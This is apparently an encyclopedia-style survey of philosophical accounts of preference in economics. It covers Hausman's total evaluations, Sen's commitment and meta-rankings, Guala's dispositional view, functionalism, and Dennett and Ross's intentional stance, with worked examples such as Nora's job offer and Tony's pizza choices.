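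Moral commitments are therefore part of the ranking. So are aesthetic considerations, passions and whims, as the economist Koen Decancq observes in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (2013), his review of the book. The agent's own advantage has no special status. In one of Hausman's examples, Abigail prefers that the Republicans regain the Senate, although she is rightly convinced that it makes no difference to her interests. The axioms also do not restrict what people prefer. Peter may prefer a side serving of mouse droppings to carrots, and he is open to criticism under the theory only if he also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy.

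Habits are harder to fit into this view. Ana, who took the canteen soup out of habit, did not treat the habit as a reason for taking it. In 2012 Hausman described a total evaluation as one that covers every consideration the agent judges relevant, which would exclude Ana's habit. Her choice would then have a cause other than preferences, beliefs and constraints, and the axiom of choice determination would fail. In 2024 he says that *all* influences on choice, other than beliefs and constraints, work through preferences. This saves the axiom, but only by including in Ana's evaluation something she never considered.

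Hausman calls choice determination, the link between preference and choice, more of a modelling decision than a substantive requirement, because once preferences cover every influence on choice apart from beliefs and constraints, only random errors can violate it. Beck concludes that an agent with true beliefs almost by definition chooses what she prefers. Citing her preference for an option then explains very little about why she chose it.

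Hausman responds by distinguishing two levels of preference. A person's final preferences are among the actions she can choose, and they depend on her preferences among the consequences and her beliefs about how likely those consequences are. For example, when a company settles a lawsuit, investors who have always wanted higher returns may come to prefer its shares to others. An economist can predict this from their wish for returns and their new beliefs about the company. This explains the investors' new preference, but Decancq replies that the problem recurs for preferences among consequences, since we can now ask where those come from.

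Totality also supports the evaluative reading less than it might seem to. Lehtinen points out that several game theorists had already said that the payoffs in a game should include everything that affects the players' choices. One of them was Binmore, who takes preferences to be patterns of choice. He and Hausman agree that a preference includes everything that affects the agent's choices, but disagree about whether it is a state of mind.

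### A ranking or a judgement

How far a preference is a state of mind depends on what Hausman means by "evaluation", and his wording has changed. His 2012 book describes preferences as more cognitive than desires and "more like judgments", because a person who prefers one thing to another has to weigh the two. He also says that total evaluation is more demanding than comparing enjoyments and leaves more room for mistakes.

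In his 2024 reply, Hausman calls preferences evaluations only in the sense that they are rankings that influence choices. The word implies nothing about where a ranking comes from, how complex or stable it is, or whether it is rational. A passage in his book already suggests this reading, since it contrasts total rankings with partial ones, not with ill-considered ones. Jill's total ranking may therefore rest partly on whim. She may have overlooked something important, and she might abandon the ranking if she thought about it for longer.

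The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as evaluations in the sense that they concern matters of value, typically in connection with what someone should do. Richard Bradley goes further in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), where he treats a preference as a judgement that one option is more desirable than another, all things considered. He agrees with Hausman that a preference reflects all the agent's relevant reasons, but he also requires the agent to have reached a verdict.

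Bradley is thinking mainly of people who are trying to decide. A buyer may know every specification of a Porsche and a Ferrari and still be unsure whether speed matters more than safety. She is asking which car is worth choosing, and she can't settle that by looking inward to find out what she already wants. She can also answer badly, for instance by misapplying her own values. Bradley accepts a weaker requirement for observers who want to explain what others do. They can attribute desires to an animal that has never made a judgement, provided the desires play the right part in causing its behaviour.

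Suppose Jill walks home by the river on a whim. In Hausman's later sense, she prefers the river to the road as long as the whim placed it higher in the ranking that moved her. In Bradley's stricter sense, she has no preference between the routes unless she has judged the river more desirable. The stricter sense fits deliberation about a career better than it fits most supermarket purchases, but economists mostly study everyday purchases like these.

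One clear advantage of the view is that it explains why rational preferences must be transitive. "Better than" is transitive for the same reason that "taller than" is, so if preferring x to y means judging x to be better, someone with circular preferences contradicts herself. Hausman takes this argument from Broome and uses it in his chapter on rationality, on the condition that preferences "constitute or imply judgments about which alternatives are better". A ranking that merely influences choice does not meet this condition, so with his thinner definition Hausman would have to rest transitivity on something like the money pump, which he also mentions.

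### Angner's objections

Hausman weakened his definition in response to Erik Angner. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Angner argues that preferences in economics are not total subjective comparative evaluations and that economists would be wrong to adopt the idea. He takes Hausman to be committed to a theory of how preferences form, in which a person performs a series of mental operations on her partial evaluations to reach a total one. He finds little sign of this in the structure of economic theory or in what economists do. The models of preference change that economists favour contain no such operations. He also thinks that cognitive science, backed by evolutionary considerations, has fairly conclusively refuted the idea that preferences require so much thought.

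Hausman replies that he never meant to give economists a theory of this kind. He argues that people would need to do unbelievably complex weighing to have complete and transitive preferences over everything. Since they don't have such preferences, there is no process to describe. He admits that some of his wording invited Angner's reading. The objection about cognitive demands therefore applies to parts of the 2012 book but not to his current account.

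The account avoids this problem by giving up some of its content. If an evaluation is any ranking that influences choice, however it arose, it is hard to say what makes it an *evaluation*. Beck suggests that Hausman's preferences could themselves be whatever inner processes select between options, and a pigeon could have those. Hausman now accepts Guala's point that committees, other animals and robots can have preferences too, with a different causal basis, and limits his own account to human beings.

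Angner objects on historical grounds that the economists who shaped the theory after the Second World War treated preferences as primitive and refused to explain their origin or their relation to anything subjective. Hausman accepts that they said this, but he denies that Samuelson and the others have authority over what the concept is, because he thinks their own practice required subjective preferences. Part of the objection is also weaker than it seems, because an economist can decline to explain where preferences come from and still believe that they are in the mind. Robbins, as Decancq notes, left the question of why people value what they do to psychologists, yet he thought we know our preferences by introspection.

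Hausman must still deal with the explicit refusal to connect preferences with subjective states. To set it aside, he has to show that economists cannot do their work without mental preferences. The five axioms alone don't show this, because they support only the claims that preferences are comparative and total, which a defender of the choice reading can accept. His case for mental preferences relies on arguments about false beliefs, games and explanation.

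Angner's most general claim is that economists do not need an explicit definition of preference. He nevertheless credits Hausman with articulating "a useful model of the theory". In logic, a model is an interpretation that makes a set of axioms true, and one set of axioms can have many models. If Angner means something like this, total evaluations are one of the things preferences could be, and economists need not choose among them.

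Hausman answers that a definition is worth having because it helps economists understand what they already do. In particular, economists who keep it in mind will remember that their explanations are trivial unless they say something about how preferences among actions are formed. This is a good reason to keep his account in mind, but it does not show that economists need a definition, since they could learn the same lesson from the investors and the lawsuit. Hausman has also moved towards Angner by saying that the claim that preferences are total expresses a modelling choice, which experiments could not refute. He recommends that choice for many predictions and explanations, but calls it a very poor one for understanding how people deliberate.

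## Sen's view that people can choose against their preferences

On Hausman's account, Jill preferred to visit her uncle, because her ranking took into account her promise to him. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen would say that she may have chosen against her preference. Since the 1970s, he has argued that economists use "preference" to mean both what a person chooses and what she expects to benefit her, and that it is a mistake to assume the two must coincide.

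### Selfishness by definition

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that economists who learn about preferences only from choices assume both too little and too much. They assume too little because they could also learn what people want in other ways, such as by asking them, and too much because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one.

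In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen showed how the two meanings of "preference" combine into an apparent proof that everybody is selfish. An economist who infers preferences from choices assigns more utility to whatever you choose. If he also takes utility to measure your interests, then as long as your choices are consistent, you serve your own interests in everything you do. This is as true of a "raving altruist" as of a "single-minded egoist". Sen calls the approach "definitional egoism" because the conclusion follows from the economist's definitions, not from evidence about people's motives.

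Binmore, Gul and Pesendorfer, who defend the choice reading, use utility only to represent choices, so they need not conclude that altruists are selfish. Sen's argument is more damaging to economists who infer what makes a person better off from her choices.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two ways in which concern for others can affect what people do. In sympathy, other people's situation directly affects your own welfare, as when knowing that a government tortures prisoners makes you sick. Commitment is acting for a reason other than your own expected welfare, even if doing so lowers that welfare. An example is being ready to do something to stop the torture because you think it is wrong, although knowing about it makes you feel no worse off.

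Sen considers action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because someone who suffers when others suffer can make herself feel better by helping them. Peacock (2019) points out in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that her relief may be a by-product of helping rather than her reason for it. He concludes that commitment differs from sympathy in the person's reason for acting, not in how much welfare she expects.

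In another of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first boy says the smaller one, and the second points out that this is the one he has. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing, because he wanted his friend to enjoy the large one. Sen takes the first boy's anger as a sign that he would have given up the large apple out of commitment. The anger is some evidence of this, but not proof, because the boy might be angry at his friend's bad manners whichever apple he wanted.

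Sen describes committed choice as counter-preferential: a person knowingly chooses something other than what she expects to be best for her. He also counts a choice that is best for her as committed if she would have made the same choice in some circumstance where it was not. A shopkeeper who gives correct change may profit from his reputation for honesty, but he is committed to honesty if he would also give correct change to a tourist who could never find out if he didn't.

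Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, lists voting, telling the truth and contributing to public goods among Sen's examples, along with people's motivation at work. Committed action need not be admirable. People also make sacrifices out of loyalty to a class or an occupation, and the cause may be a bad one. Cudd also sets out three assumptions that Sen found in the economists' idea of self-interest:

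- Self-centred welfare: a person's welfare depends only on what she consumes.
- Self-welfare goal: her only goal is to maximise her own welfare.
- Self-goal choice: she always chooses what best serves her own goals, whatever they are.

Acting from sympathy violates only self-centred welfare, whereas commitment, as Sen described it in 1977, violates the self-welfare goal. Peter and Schmid (2005) report in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that by 1985 he had gone further and argued that commitment can also violate self-goal choice.

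### One refusal under three readings

Suppose Nora, a university chemist, gets a job offer from a tobacco company at twice her salary. She expects she would be happier in the new job and would soon stop thinking about smokers. But she believes it is wrong to help sell cigarettes, so she turns the offer down.

On the choice reading, Nora prefers the university job because she chose it, or would choose it whenever she had both offers. Her principle is not part of her preference. On Hausman's reading, she prefers the university job because she ranks it higher after considering everything, including her principle, and this ranking led her to refuse the tobacco job. On Sen's reading, she prefers the tobacco job in the sense that she expects to be better off in it, but her commitment led her to choose against that preference.

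All three descriptions fit the same facts. Hausman and Sen can agree that Nora gave up some welfare for a principle and that she thought the refusal right on balance. Their disagreement is partly about what "preference" means. If it means expected welfare, Hausman can agree that people choose against their preferences, but if it means a total ranking, Sen could hardly find a case in which they do.

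### Rankings of rankings

Sen argues that economists expect too much of a single preference ordering when they use it to represent a person's interests, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He says that someone who had no use for the distinctions among these three things "must be a bit of a fool".

*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) traces how Sen tried to improve on earlier accounts of preference. The economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two rankings, one for her ethical preferences and one for her subjective preferences. Sen thought this an advance, but it does not settle what a person should choose when the two conflict. He proposed that we also consider her meta-ranking, which is how she ranks the rankings themselves.

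Suppose Nora could also work for a cancer charity at very low pay. She might then have three rankings of the jobs.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| By her expected welfare | Tobacco | University | Charity |
| By what she would choose | University | Charity | Tobacco |
| By her moral views | Charity | University | Tobacco |

If her meta-ranking puts the moral ranking first, the ranking by choice second and the ranking by welfare last, she thinks she behaves better than a selfish person would, but not as well as she should. A colleague might make the same choices simply because the university job would make her happiest and the tobacco job least happy. An economist who knew only their choices could not tell the two women apart.

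A meta-ranking can also concern tastes. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of a person who prefers lamb but wishes she liked vegetarian food more. She may order the vegetarian dish because of that wish, although she would enjoy the lamb more.

Meta-rankings describe people's moral judgements better than they predict their choices. Nora puts her moral ranking first but does not act on it, and she stays at the university. To predict what she will do, we would still have to know how far she lives up to her own standards. Sen's proposal therefore leaves open much the same question as Harsanyi's. Lehtinen notes that Sen has never explicitly endorsed models that give each person several utility functions. He may only have wanted economists to say which ranking they mean.

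### Hausman's reply

Hausman agrees with Sen that commitment is important and that economists have neglected it, but since 2005 he has argued that commitment is one of the causes of a person's preferences and does not compete with them. He thinks economists lose too much if they let other motives override preferences, and asks, "If preference and belief do not determine choice, what will?" He also wants to keep what a preference is separate from what it depends on.

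Hausman and Sen have argued over an incident on an aeroplane. Sen, in a window seat, lowers the shade so that the passenger beside him can play a computer game Sen thinks silly. Sen says he is acting under a restriction he has accepted out of courtesy. Hausman answers that this is not a real constraint, because Sen could have left the shade up. He adds that an observer will think Sen chose against his preference only if she misidentifies the alternatives. In Hausman's view, Sen most prefers to lower the shade, given that he accepts the rules of courtesy.

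Lehtinen is not convinced by this reply, because it is not very plausible that Sen preferred to lower the shade. An observer might be mistaken about Sen's options, but Sen knew what they were. The reply persuades only those who already accept that preferences are total. Yet Lehtinen also thinks that total preferences suit much of economics, where the aim is often to work out the joint consequences of many people's choices and each person's reasons matter less.

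Hausman is right that we can predict Nora's choice if we know that she ranks the university job first, all things considered, but not if we know only that she expects to be better off at the tobacco company and might act against that expectation. But to find out her total ranking before she answers the company, we would have to ask how strongly she feels about cigarettes and how much she needs the money, which are the motives Sen wants economists to distinguish.

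### Acting on goals that are not one's own

Sen's later claim is harder to treat as a matter of wording. In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), he holds that a person can follow rules that take her beyond pursuing her own goals, even unselfish ones. The philosopher Philip Pettit objected to this claim the same year.

Pettit distinguishes between goal-modifying and goal-displacing commitment. If Nora comes to want fewer people to smoke, and refuses the job for that reason, her commitment has modified her goals and she is still pursuing them. If her commitment were goal-displacing, she would act on something other than her own goals, such as somebody else's. It is hard to see how she could do this intentionally, because trying to achieve something seems to make it one of her goals. Cudd puts the problem as a dilemma: if the motive comes from outside Nora, the refusal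 is not really her own action, but if it comes from within her, it has not displaced her goals.

Pettit nevertheless offers an account of committed action. According to Peter and Schmid, he distinguishes "phenomenal" desires from "non-phenomenal" ones. A phenomenal desire is one that a person feels, such as a longing for sunlight. In the window seat, Sen may feel no wish to help his neighbour play, but he still desires to do so in the weaker sense that he intentionally acts to bring it about. On this reading, people can act on other people's goals against everything they feel like doing, by making those goals their own, at least for the moment. They are therefore still pursuing their own goals, as self-goal choice requires.

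Other philosophers defend more of what Sen said. Hans Bernhard Schmid argues that Sen's view makes sense if some goals are collective. A worker on strike may be pursuing a goal that belongs to the strikers together rather than to her privately. Cudd suggests that some commitments are tacit, meaning they regulate what people do without becoming conscious or explicit. When a woman tells a stranger the correct time, lying doesn't occur to her. Her commitment to honesty is her own, but she probably hasn't made honesty a goal.

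Following a rule and having a goal can lead to different behaviour. If the neighbour's battery runs out, a passenger whose goal is that his neighbour should play might lend him a charger, while one who merely follows a rule against getting in other people's way would go back to his book. Pettit could reply that the second passenger also has a goal, namely to follow the rule. This preserves the assumption of self-goal choice, but only by counting the reason for any intentional action as a goal, so that no such action could be evidence against the assumption.

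### Whether separating motives changes any prediction

Sen objects that a single preference ranking hides the structure of a person's motives. He mocks the "rational fool decked in the glory of his one all-purpose preference ordering". His criticism matters in practice if people who make the same choice for different reasons would respond differently when their circumstances change.

Suppose two other chemists, Owen and Petra, also refuse the tobacco job. Owen would like to take it but fears that his friends would despise him. Petra refuses because thinking about sick smokers would make her miserable. Nora, as before, expects to be happier in the job but thinks taking it would be wrong.

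| Change | Nora (commitment) | Owen (self-interest) | Petra (sympathy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends stop caring who works in tobacco | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| The thought of sick smokers stops being upsetting | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| The salary rises enough to make up for any scorn or distress | Refuses, unless her principle has a price | Accepts | Accepts |

An economist can predict these differences if he knows why all three refused, but not if he knows only that they did. Sen is right about this, and his point is about more than the use of words. But Hausman can make the same predictions, because he derives preferences among actions from beliefs and from preferences among consequences. Owen's ranking changes when he no longer expects scorn, and Nora's does not. A defender of the choice reading can also fit the table by treating "the job with scorn" and "the job without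 scorn" as different options. But he will not know what Owen would choose from the new menu until he observes the choice or learns something about Owen's motives.

Social norms raise a similar difficulty for testing whether choices are consistent. In one of Sen's examples, a woman takes the last mango from a basket if nobody is left to choose after her, but out of politeness takes an apple if somebody is. An observer can make these choices consistent by describing her options in more detail, but he needs to know about the norm to see which details matter. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

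Sen also held in 1977 that economists cannot establish how important commitment is by observing choices alone, and must draw on introspection and discussion. This is somewhat too strong, since an observer could learn a good deal about the chemists' motives by watching how they respond to the changes in the table, though it would not be easy. If Nora accepts the job a year later, she may have had a price all along or may have changed her mind about tobacco, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her.

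How much ignoring commitment distorts economists' results depends on what they study, as Sen said. Cudd reports that Keith Dowding thinks the assumption of self-centred welfare is close enough to the truth to give correct estimates of total demand in a market. This is plausible for soup and salad, but much less so for voting or effort at work, which are among Sen's examples.

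## Views between choice and evaluation: dispositions, functional roles and interpretation

Economists attribute preferences to groups and animals as well as to individual people. They study what households buy, how firms respond to prices and how hard a laboratory mouse will work for one kind of water rather than another. The evaluative reading fits these cases badly because a household, for example, has no single mind to rank two holidays. The choice reading covers them, but only by treating preference and choice as the same thing.

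Some philosophers therefore look for a position between choice and evaluation. Guala takes preferences to be dispositions. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Dietrich and List take them to be mental states identified by their role in producing action. Don Ross, an economist and philosopher, draws on Daniel Dennett's work on how we interpret one another to defend economists' use of preferences, most recently in *The intentional stance and revealed preference* (2025).

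### Preferences as dispositions

Guala defines a system as having a disposition to do B in circumstances C if its causal properties make it do B when C occurs. For preferences, the circumstances include what the agent believes. Guala takes the phrase "belief-dependent dispositions" from Hausman's 2012 book. On this account, Ana prefers soup to salad if something about her leads her to take soup when she believes she can have either.

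We can attribute a disposition without knowing its causal basis, which is whatever connects the circumstances to the behaviour. Cooks knew that salt dissolves in water long before chemists knew that water separates it into ions. One disposition can also have several causal bases, which philosophers call multiple realisation. Guala's example is Tony, who once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he had a gut reaction. The second time, he felt nothing but remembered the illness and decided against the pizza. By the third time, he avoided it out of habit. Guala counts all three refusals as showing the same preference. Ana's habit of taking soup, which was hard to fit into Hausman's account, fits into this one.

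But repeating a choice is not enough for a preference. A preference also implies something about what the agent would do if costs changed. Tony might leave his favourite restaurant if it charged five dollars more for his usual pizza. Guala contrasts this with a cocaine user who takes the same amount at any price, and says that preferences do not explain the user's behaviour, though he admits that few addicts are so insensitive to cost. He treats moral commitments in the same way. The theory of choice applies to Nora's refusal of the tobacco job if some salary would persuade her to accept, but not if she would refuse at every salary.

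On Guala's view, it is therefore false that someone prefers x to y if she would not choose x in the relevant circumstances, whatever she has chosen so far. It is less clear whether preferences cause choices. Guala calls them "genuine (i.e. causally effective) explanatory variables", but on his definition it is the causal basis that produces the choice. If we are told that Tony refused because of his preference, we learn that something lasting in Tony was responsible, but not what it was. Guala acknowledges this limit with Molière's joke about the doctor who says that opium makes people sleep because it has the power to make them sleep.

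Psychologists can often explain why people have the preferences they do. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present situation, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. They added a psychological account of how people simplify the options before comparing them. Guala points out that this account explains why people's preferences follow a certain pattern, whereas choice theorists use preferences to explain behaviour. An economist can accept the psychology without changing her idea of what a preference is.

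### The same preferences in a person and a committee

In his main argument that preferences need not be mental, Guala compares a car buyer choosing between cars X, Y and Z with a university hiring committee choosing between Smith, Jones and Brown.

| Buyer's criterion | Committee member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | First | X / Smith | Y / Jones | Z / Brown |
| Speed | Second | Z / Brown | X / Smith | Y / Jones |
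| Price | Third | Y / Jones | Z / Brown | X / Smith |

Weighing the three criteria is hard, so the buyer compares two cars at a time and picks the one that is better on more criteria. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. Her preferences form a cycle. The committee also compares candidates two at a time, because the university's rules require it, and decides by majority vote. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one.

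The two patterns match exactly, but they have different explanations. The buyer uses a shortcut to save mental effort, and she might become consistent if someone presented the cars differently. The committee members take no shortcut, and each has a transitive ranking. The circle comes from the voting procedure, so the university would have to change its rules to remove it. Guala suggests "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans" as the slogan of his paper.

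Guala compares "preference" with "force" in physics. Physicists discovered different kinds of force and developed electromagnetic theory alongside the theory of gravitation, but they kept the general concept. Similarly, economists can keep one concept of preference while different sciences explain the preferences of different agents. Guala also mentions fitness in biology without developing the comparison. Presumably he means that animals can be fit for different reasons, such as speed or camouflage.

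Biologists already study other animals in this way. When mice have to work for different types of water, their behaviour fits a demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. One human group Guala describes is a family in which the husband prefers mountains and the wife prefers the sea. They agree to spend half of each holiday in each place, so the family treats mountains and sea as complements, although neither spouse does. A group's information can also differ from its members' beliefs, for example when all the members of a hiring committee know something about a candidate that the rules forbid them to consider.

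Hausman concedes that his account covers only human preferences. This brings him close to Guala, since a total evaluation could be the causal basis of the disposition in people. Hausman still holds that a person's disposition to choose, given her beliefs, is a mental preference. Guala can agree in Tony's case, because disgust, memory and habit are all psychological. He denies only that preferences are mental in every case where economists find them.

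### Preferences as states that motivate

Dietrich and List agree with Guala that preferences are real and distinct from choices, but classify them as mental states. In their example, Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes that Starbucks has some and his office doesn't. His belief represents the world to him, and his preference moves him to act. According to functionalism, playing this kind of role is what makes a state mental, whatever it is made of. Dietrich and List rely on the weaker claim that playing such a role is a sign of a mental state, so mental states can also have other features, such as what it feels like to be in them.

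Their argument that preferences are real has three premises:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions include relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs, and could not be true without them.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally accept that whatever the best theories require corresponds to something real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
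3. Economics is a normal science.

Physicists reason this way about things they cannot see. Nobody has seen an electron, but its trail through a cloud chamber is good evidence that it exists. The standard theory of particles requires the Higgs boson, so physicists who accepted the theory were committed to the particle's existence before any experiment detected it. Likewise, economists who use preferences in their theories should accept that people have them, even if purchases are the only evidence.

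On this view, a statement about someone's preferences can be false even if it fits all of that person's choices. The guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake may care about manners, or he may want the other guests' approval. Both explanations could predict the same choices, but Dietrich and List hold that at most one is correct, and that we might find out which by asking him. They also hold that preferences can cause choices, since a preference is a state that motivates action. As for who can have preferences, they allow that economic theory sometimes applies to firms and non-human animals. List and Philip Pettit have defended the idea that groups can have mental states.

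Dietrich and List distinguish the mind from the brain more carefully than Gul and Pesendorfer do. They suggest that Gul and Pesendorfer's case for a "mindless economics" is better understood as a case for a "brainless" one. An economist can set aside neuroscience and still explain choices by what people want and believe.

Moscati objects that Dietrich and List make every concept in decision theory real by fiat. He also denies that economists have a single best theory. Some researchers, following Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer, explain decisions by simple rules of thumb rather than preferences. If their models are as good as the standard ones, it is unclear whether we should believe in preferences or in rules of thumb. This second objection is more serious because Dietrich and List themselves count these models as eligible theories of economic behaviour, so their conclusion depends on which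 theory proves best.

A further difficulty is that a utility function can play its role in a theory without describing a motive in the agent. Samuelson's rolling ball minimises an integral, which is a real quantity but does not motivate the ball. To show that a utility function describes a mental state, we must therefore show that something in the agent motivates its choices, as well as that the function plays the right role in the equations. It is easy to accept that people have such motives, since they can often tell us what moved them, but harder to accept that a firm or a jellyfish does.

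### How much functionalism adds

Guala thinks functionalists win the argument too easily. If a preference is mental simply because it motivates, then economists who wanted to keep the mind out of their subject have been talking about the mind all along. He asks why anyone would then resist calling preferences mental. Many economists actually resist the use of psychologists' theories and methods in the study of choice. Early functionalists, many of them interested in artificial intelligence, hoped to study the mind without examining the brain, much as one can study software without knowing the hardware. Behavioural economists, by contrast, want to "look under the hood" of economic decisions.

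Functionalism could be true even though, as Guala rightly says, it would not end this quarrel. Dietrich and List can reply that what preferences are is a separate question from what evidence economists should use. Guala's argument about scope is better. He thinks it would be worth calling the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots mental if a single science could explain them all, but he considers such a science unlikely.

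Beck considers it an advantage that functionalists can leave psychology as unspecified as Thoma does. Thoma objects that economists' preferences are far more detailed than the desires of everyday psychology and so don't play the same role. Beck answers that economic theory could define the role, just as some functionalists let cognitive psychology define the roles of the states it describes. This answer meets Thoma's objection but strengthens Guala's, because if economists can define the role as they need it, they learn little more from being told that the state is mental.

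Clarke asks what a functionalist claims beyond a description of behaviour. Suppose two cleaning robots both clean a dirty kitchen before a dirty hall, and a dirty hall before a dirty bedroom. Each has a guest-mode switch that reverses this order. The first robot stores a score for each room and goes to the dirty room with the highest score. Flipping the switch changes the scores. The second robot has two lists of seven instructions instead of scores. Each list has one instruction for each combination of dirty rooms, and the switch selects which list the robot follows.

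The robots behave identically, and the first clearly has inner states that act as utilities. But an engineer could also define the second robot's "utility for the kitchen" as high when one list is active and low when the other is. The switch then sets the robot's utilities, which determine its choices. Clarke argues that this can be done very generally, because outside circumstances affect choices only through inner states. We can sort those states into groups and label each group with whatever utility the theory requires. The functionalist's only claim beyond the description of behaviour is then that the groups form genuine variables, which not every grouping does. Being solid, liquid or gas is a genuine variable, but many would deny that "a red solid or a blue liquid" is a value of one.

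Functionalists could exclude the second robot by setting stricter conditions. They might require that all of a variable's states occur in the same region of the brain, but then an economic model would include a risky guess about neuroscience. Clarke favours requiring that a variable could, in principle, have had a different value. An engineer could reset the first robot's scores to produce any of the six possible orders of three rooms, whereas the second robot's lists allow only two. Applied to people, the condition implies that someone could in principle alter a voter so that she ranked centrists first, neo-Nazis second and social democrats last. Clarke doubts that anyone's choices are so malleable. Such a change might be less surprising if someone had unlimited power to rewire her brain, but an economist who models ordinary voters need not make any claim about that.

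Clarke breaks the question of what economics is for into more specific ones. He asks whether it ultimately aims to identify:

- the brain structures behind people's choices
- the causes and effects of their utilities and beliefs, and if so which ones
- how far their choices could be altered
- their intentional choices, or merely the movements of their bodies.

The robots illustrate his remaining question, about what counts as a genuine variable. How economists answer these questions affects which evidence is relevant. Suppose Eve expects to hear her favourite Aerosmith song and says she isn't disappointed when it doesn't come on. If economists want to know how utilities affect emotions, her report counts directly against a model that gives the song a high utility. If they care only about what she would choose, they also need an argument that people who feel no disappointment choose differently.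 An economist can therefore side with the mentalists on one question and with their opponents on another, as Clarke and Thoma both do.

### Preferences and the intentional stance

Dennett sees no reason to treat the two robots differently. His intentional stance is the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dietrich and List illustrate it with a cat that appears in the kitchen when its owner is preparing food. We can explain this by supposing that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen, whereas we would fail if we tried to trace the signals from its nose through its brain to its muscles. If the cat then smells food in the living room, we can predict that it will go there.

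Dietrich and List see this as a reason to believe that the cat has the corresponding mental states. For Dennett, being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. We gain nothing by saying that a ball wants to reach the bottom of a slope, because we can already predict where it will go using simple physics.

Ross has argued for many years that the intentional stance is the best defence of the core method of mainstream microeconomics. His 2005 book *Economic Theory and Cognitive Science* challenged the idea that economics rests on everyday psychology, and *Are we witnessing a revolution in methodology of economics?* (2008) traces much of that challenge to Dennett. On this approach, an economist who fits a utility function to a shopper's purchases is doing what the cat's owner does, but with more precision. She is looking for a pattern she can see only by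 treating the shopper as an agent with goals.

On this view, the shopper does not prefer x to y if attributing the preference doesn't help to predict what she does, or if a different set of preferences and beliefs predicts it better. If two sets do equally well on everything she does or would do, including what she says, Dennett sees no further fact that would make one of them correct. Dietrich and List would say there could be one. The views also differ about causes. For Dennett, no single part of the cat has to correspond to its wanting food. The desire can still explain the cat's behaviour in one sense, because from it we learn that the cat would have gone elsewhere if the food had been elsewhere. Anyone who thinks that a cause must be a separate inner state will find this too weak.

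Firms, animals and machines can all have preferences on this view, as long as the stance predicts what they do. In *The Economic Agent* (2012), Ross responds to the complaint that people differ from the agents in economic models. His subtitle, *Not Human, But Important*, suggests that he accepts the difference and defends the models anyway. It is harder than it seems to establish whether people adopt the stance towards machines. Experimenters usually show people pictures of robots and ask them to choose between mental and non-mental descriptions of the robots' actions. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, objects that this captures only one aspect of the stance. A person might say that a robot "wants" a cup without predicting its next move from the assumption that it is rational, and economists are interested in that kind of prediction.

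People worry that an AI system will behave in new and dangerous ways after its release because it has the wrong goal. A commenter on the online post *grokking the intentional stance* replies that if having a goal only means being predictable by the intentional stance, we still need to know why the system is predictable. Economists face the same question when they use past choices to predict choices from new menus. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robots adds a study to the house. The first robot needs one new score in each mode, and can then deal with every combination of rooms. The second needs eight new instructions on each list, and until it gets them nobody can predict what it will do when the study is dirty. Both robots behaved the same way before the study was added, but we had better reason to expect the first robot's pattern to continue.

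Real shoppers also fit the pattern imperfectly. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, Harrison and Ross (2023) propose a quantitative version of Dennett's strategy for economists who study the welfare of people with inconsistent choices. The idea suits inconsistent choices because a pattern can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Afriat's score, 0.8 for Beth, is one measure of how closely purchases fit a utility function.

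Ross also holds that economics is mainly about markets. According to Moscati, Ross reads Gul and Pesendorfer as describing the choices of whole populations, in which individual peculiarities can be ignored. Total demand for pizza may respond regularly to prices even if some customers act on disgust, others on memory and others on habit. Moscati replies that this does not help us understand models of individual decisions, which have occupied many economists for the past forty years. An economist who models Tony alone still has to say what would make it true that Tony prefers one pizza to another.

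## Whether preferences can be read from choices without knowing beliefs

An economist who wants to learn Tony's preferences from his choices also has to know what he believes. In another of Guala's cases, Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he wrongly believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent also goes to Bella Napoli, but he has the opposite preference and believes that both restaurants are open.

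Beck calls the objection based on such cases the argument from belief. If preferring one thing to another were simply choosing it, anyone who knew what Tony chose would know what he preferred. The table shows where a man will eat, given what he prefers and believes.

| | Believes both are open | Believes Vesuvio is closed | Believes Bella Napoli is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers Vesuvio | Vesuvio | Bella Napoli | Vesuvio |
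| Prefers Bella Napoli | Bella Napoli | Bella Napoli | Vesuvio |

Tony's dinner at Bella Napoli fits three of the six combinations of preference and belief. We can infer his preference from where he ate if we know he thought both restaurants were open, but not if he thought one was closed. Conversely, if we know he prefers Vesuvio, we can infer from the same dinner that he thought Vesuvio was closed. Since we need to know either the preference or the belief to infer the other, we can't define both in terms of behaviour.

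Watching Tony for longer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose he alternates between the two restaurants for a month. He may prefer Vesuvio and believe it closes every other night, or he may prefer Bella Napoli and believe the same about it.

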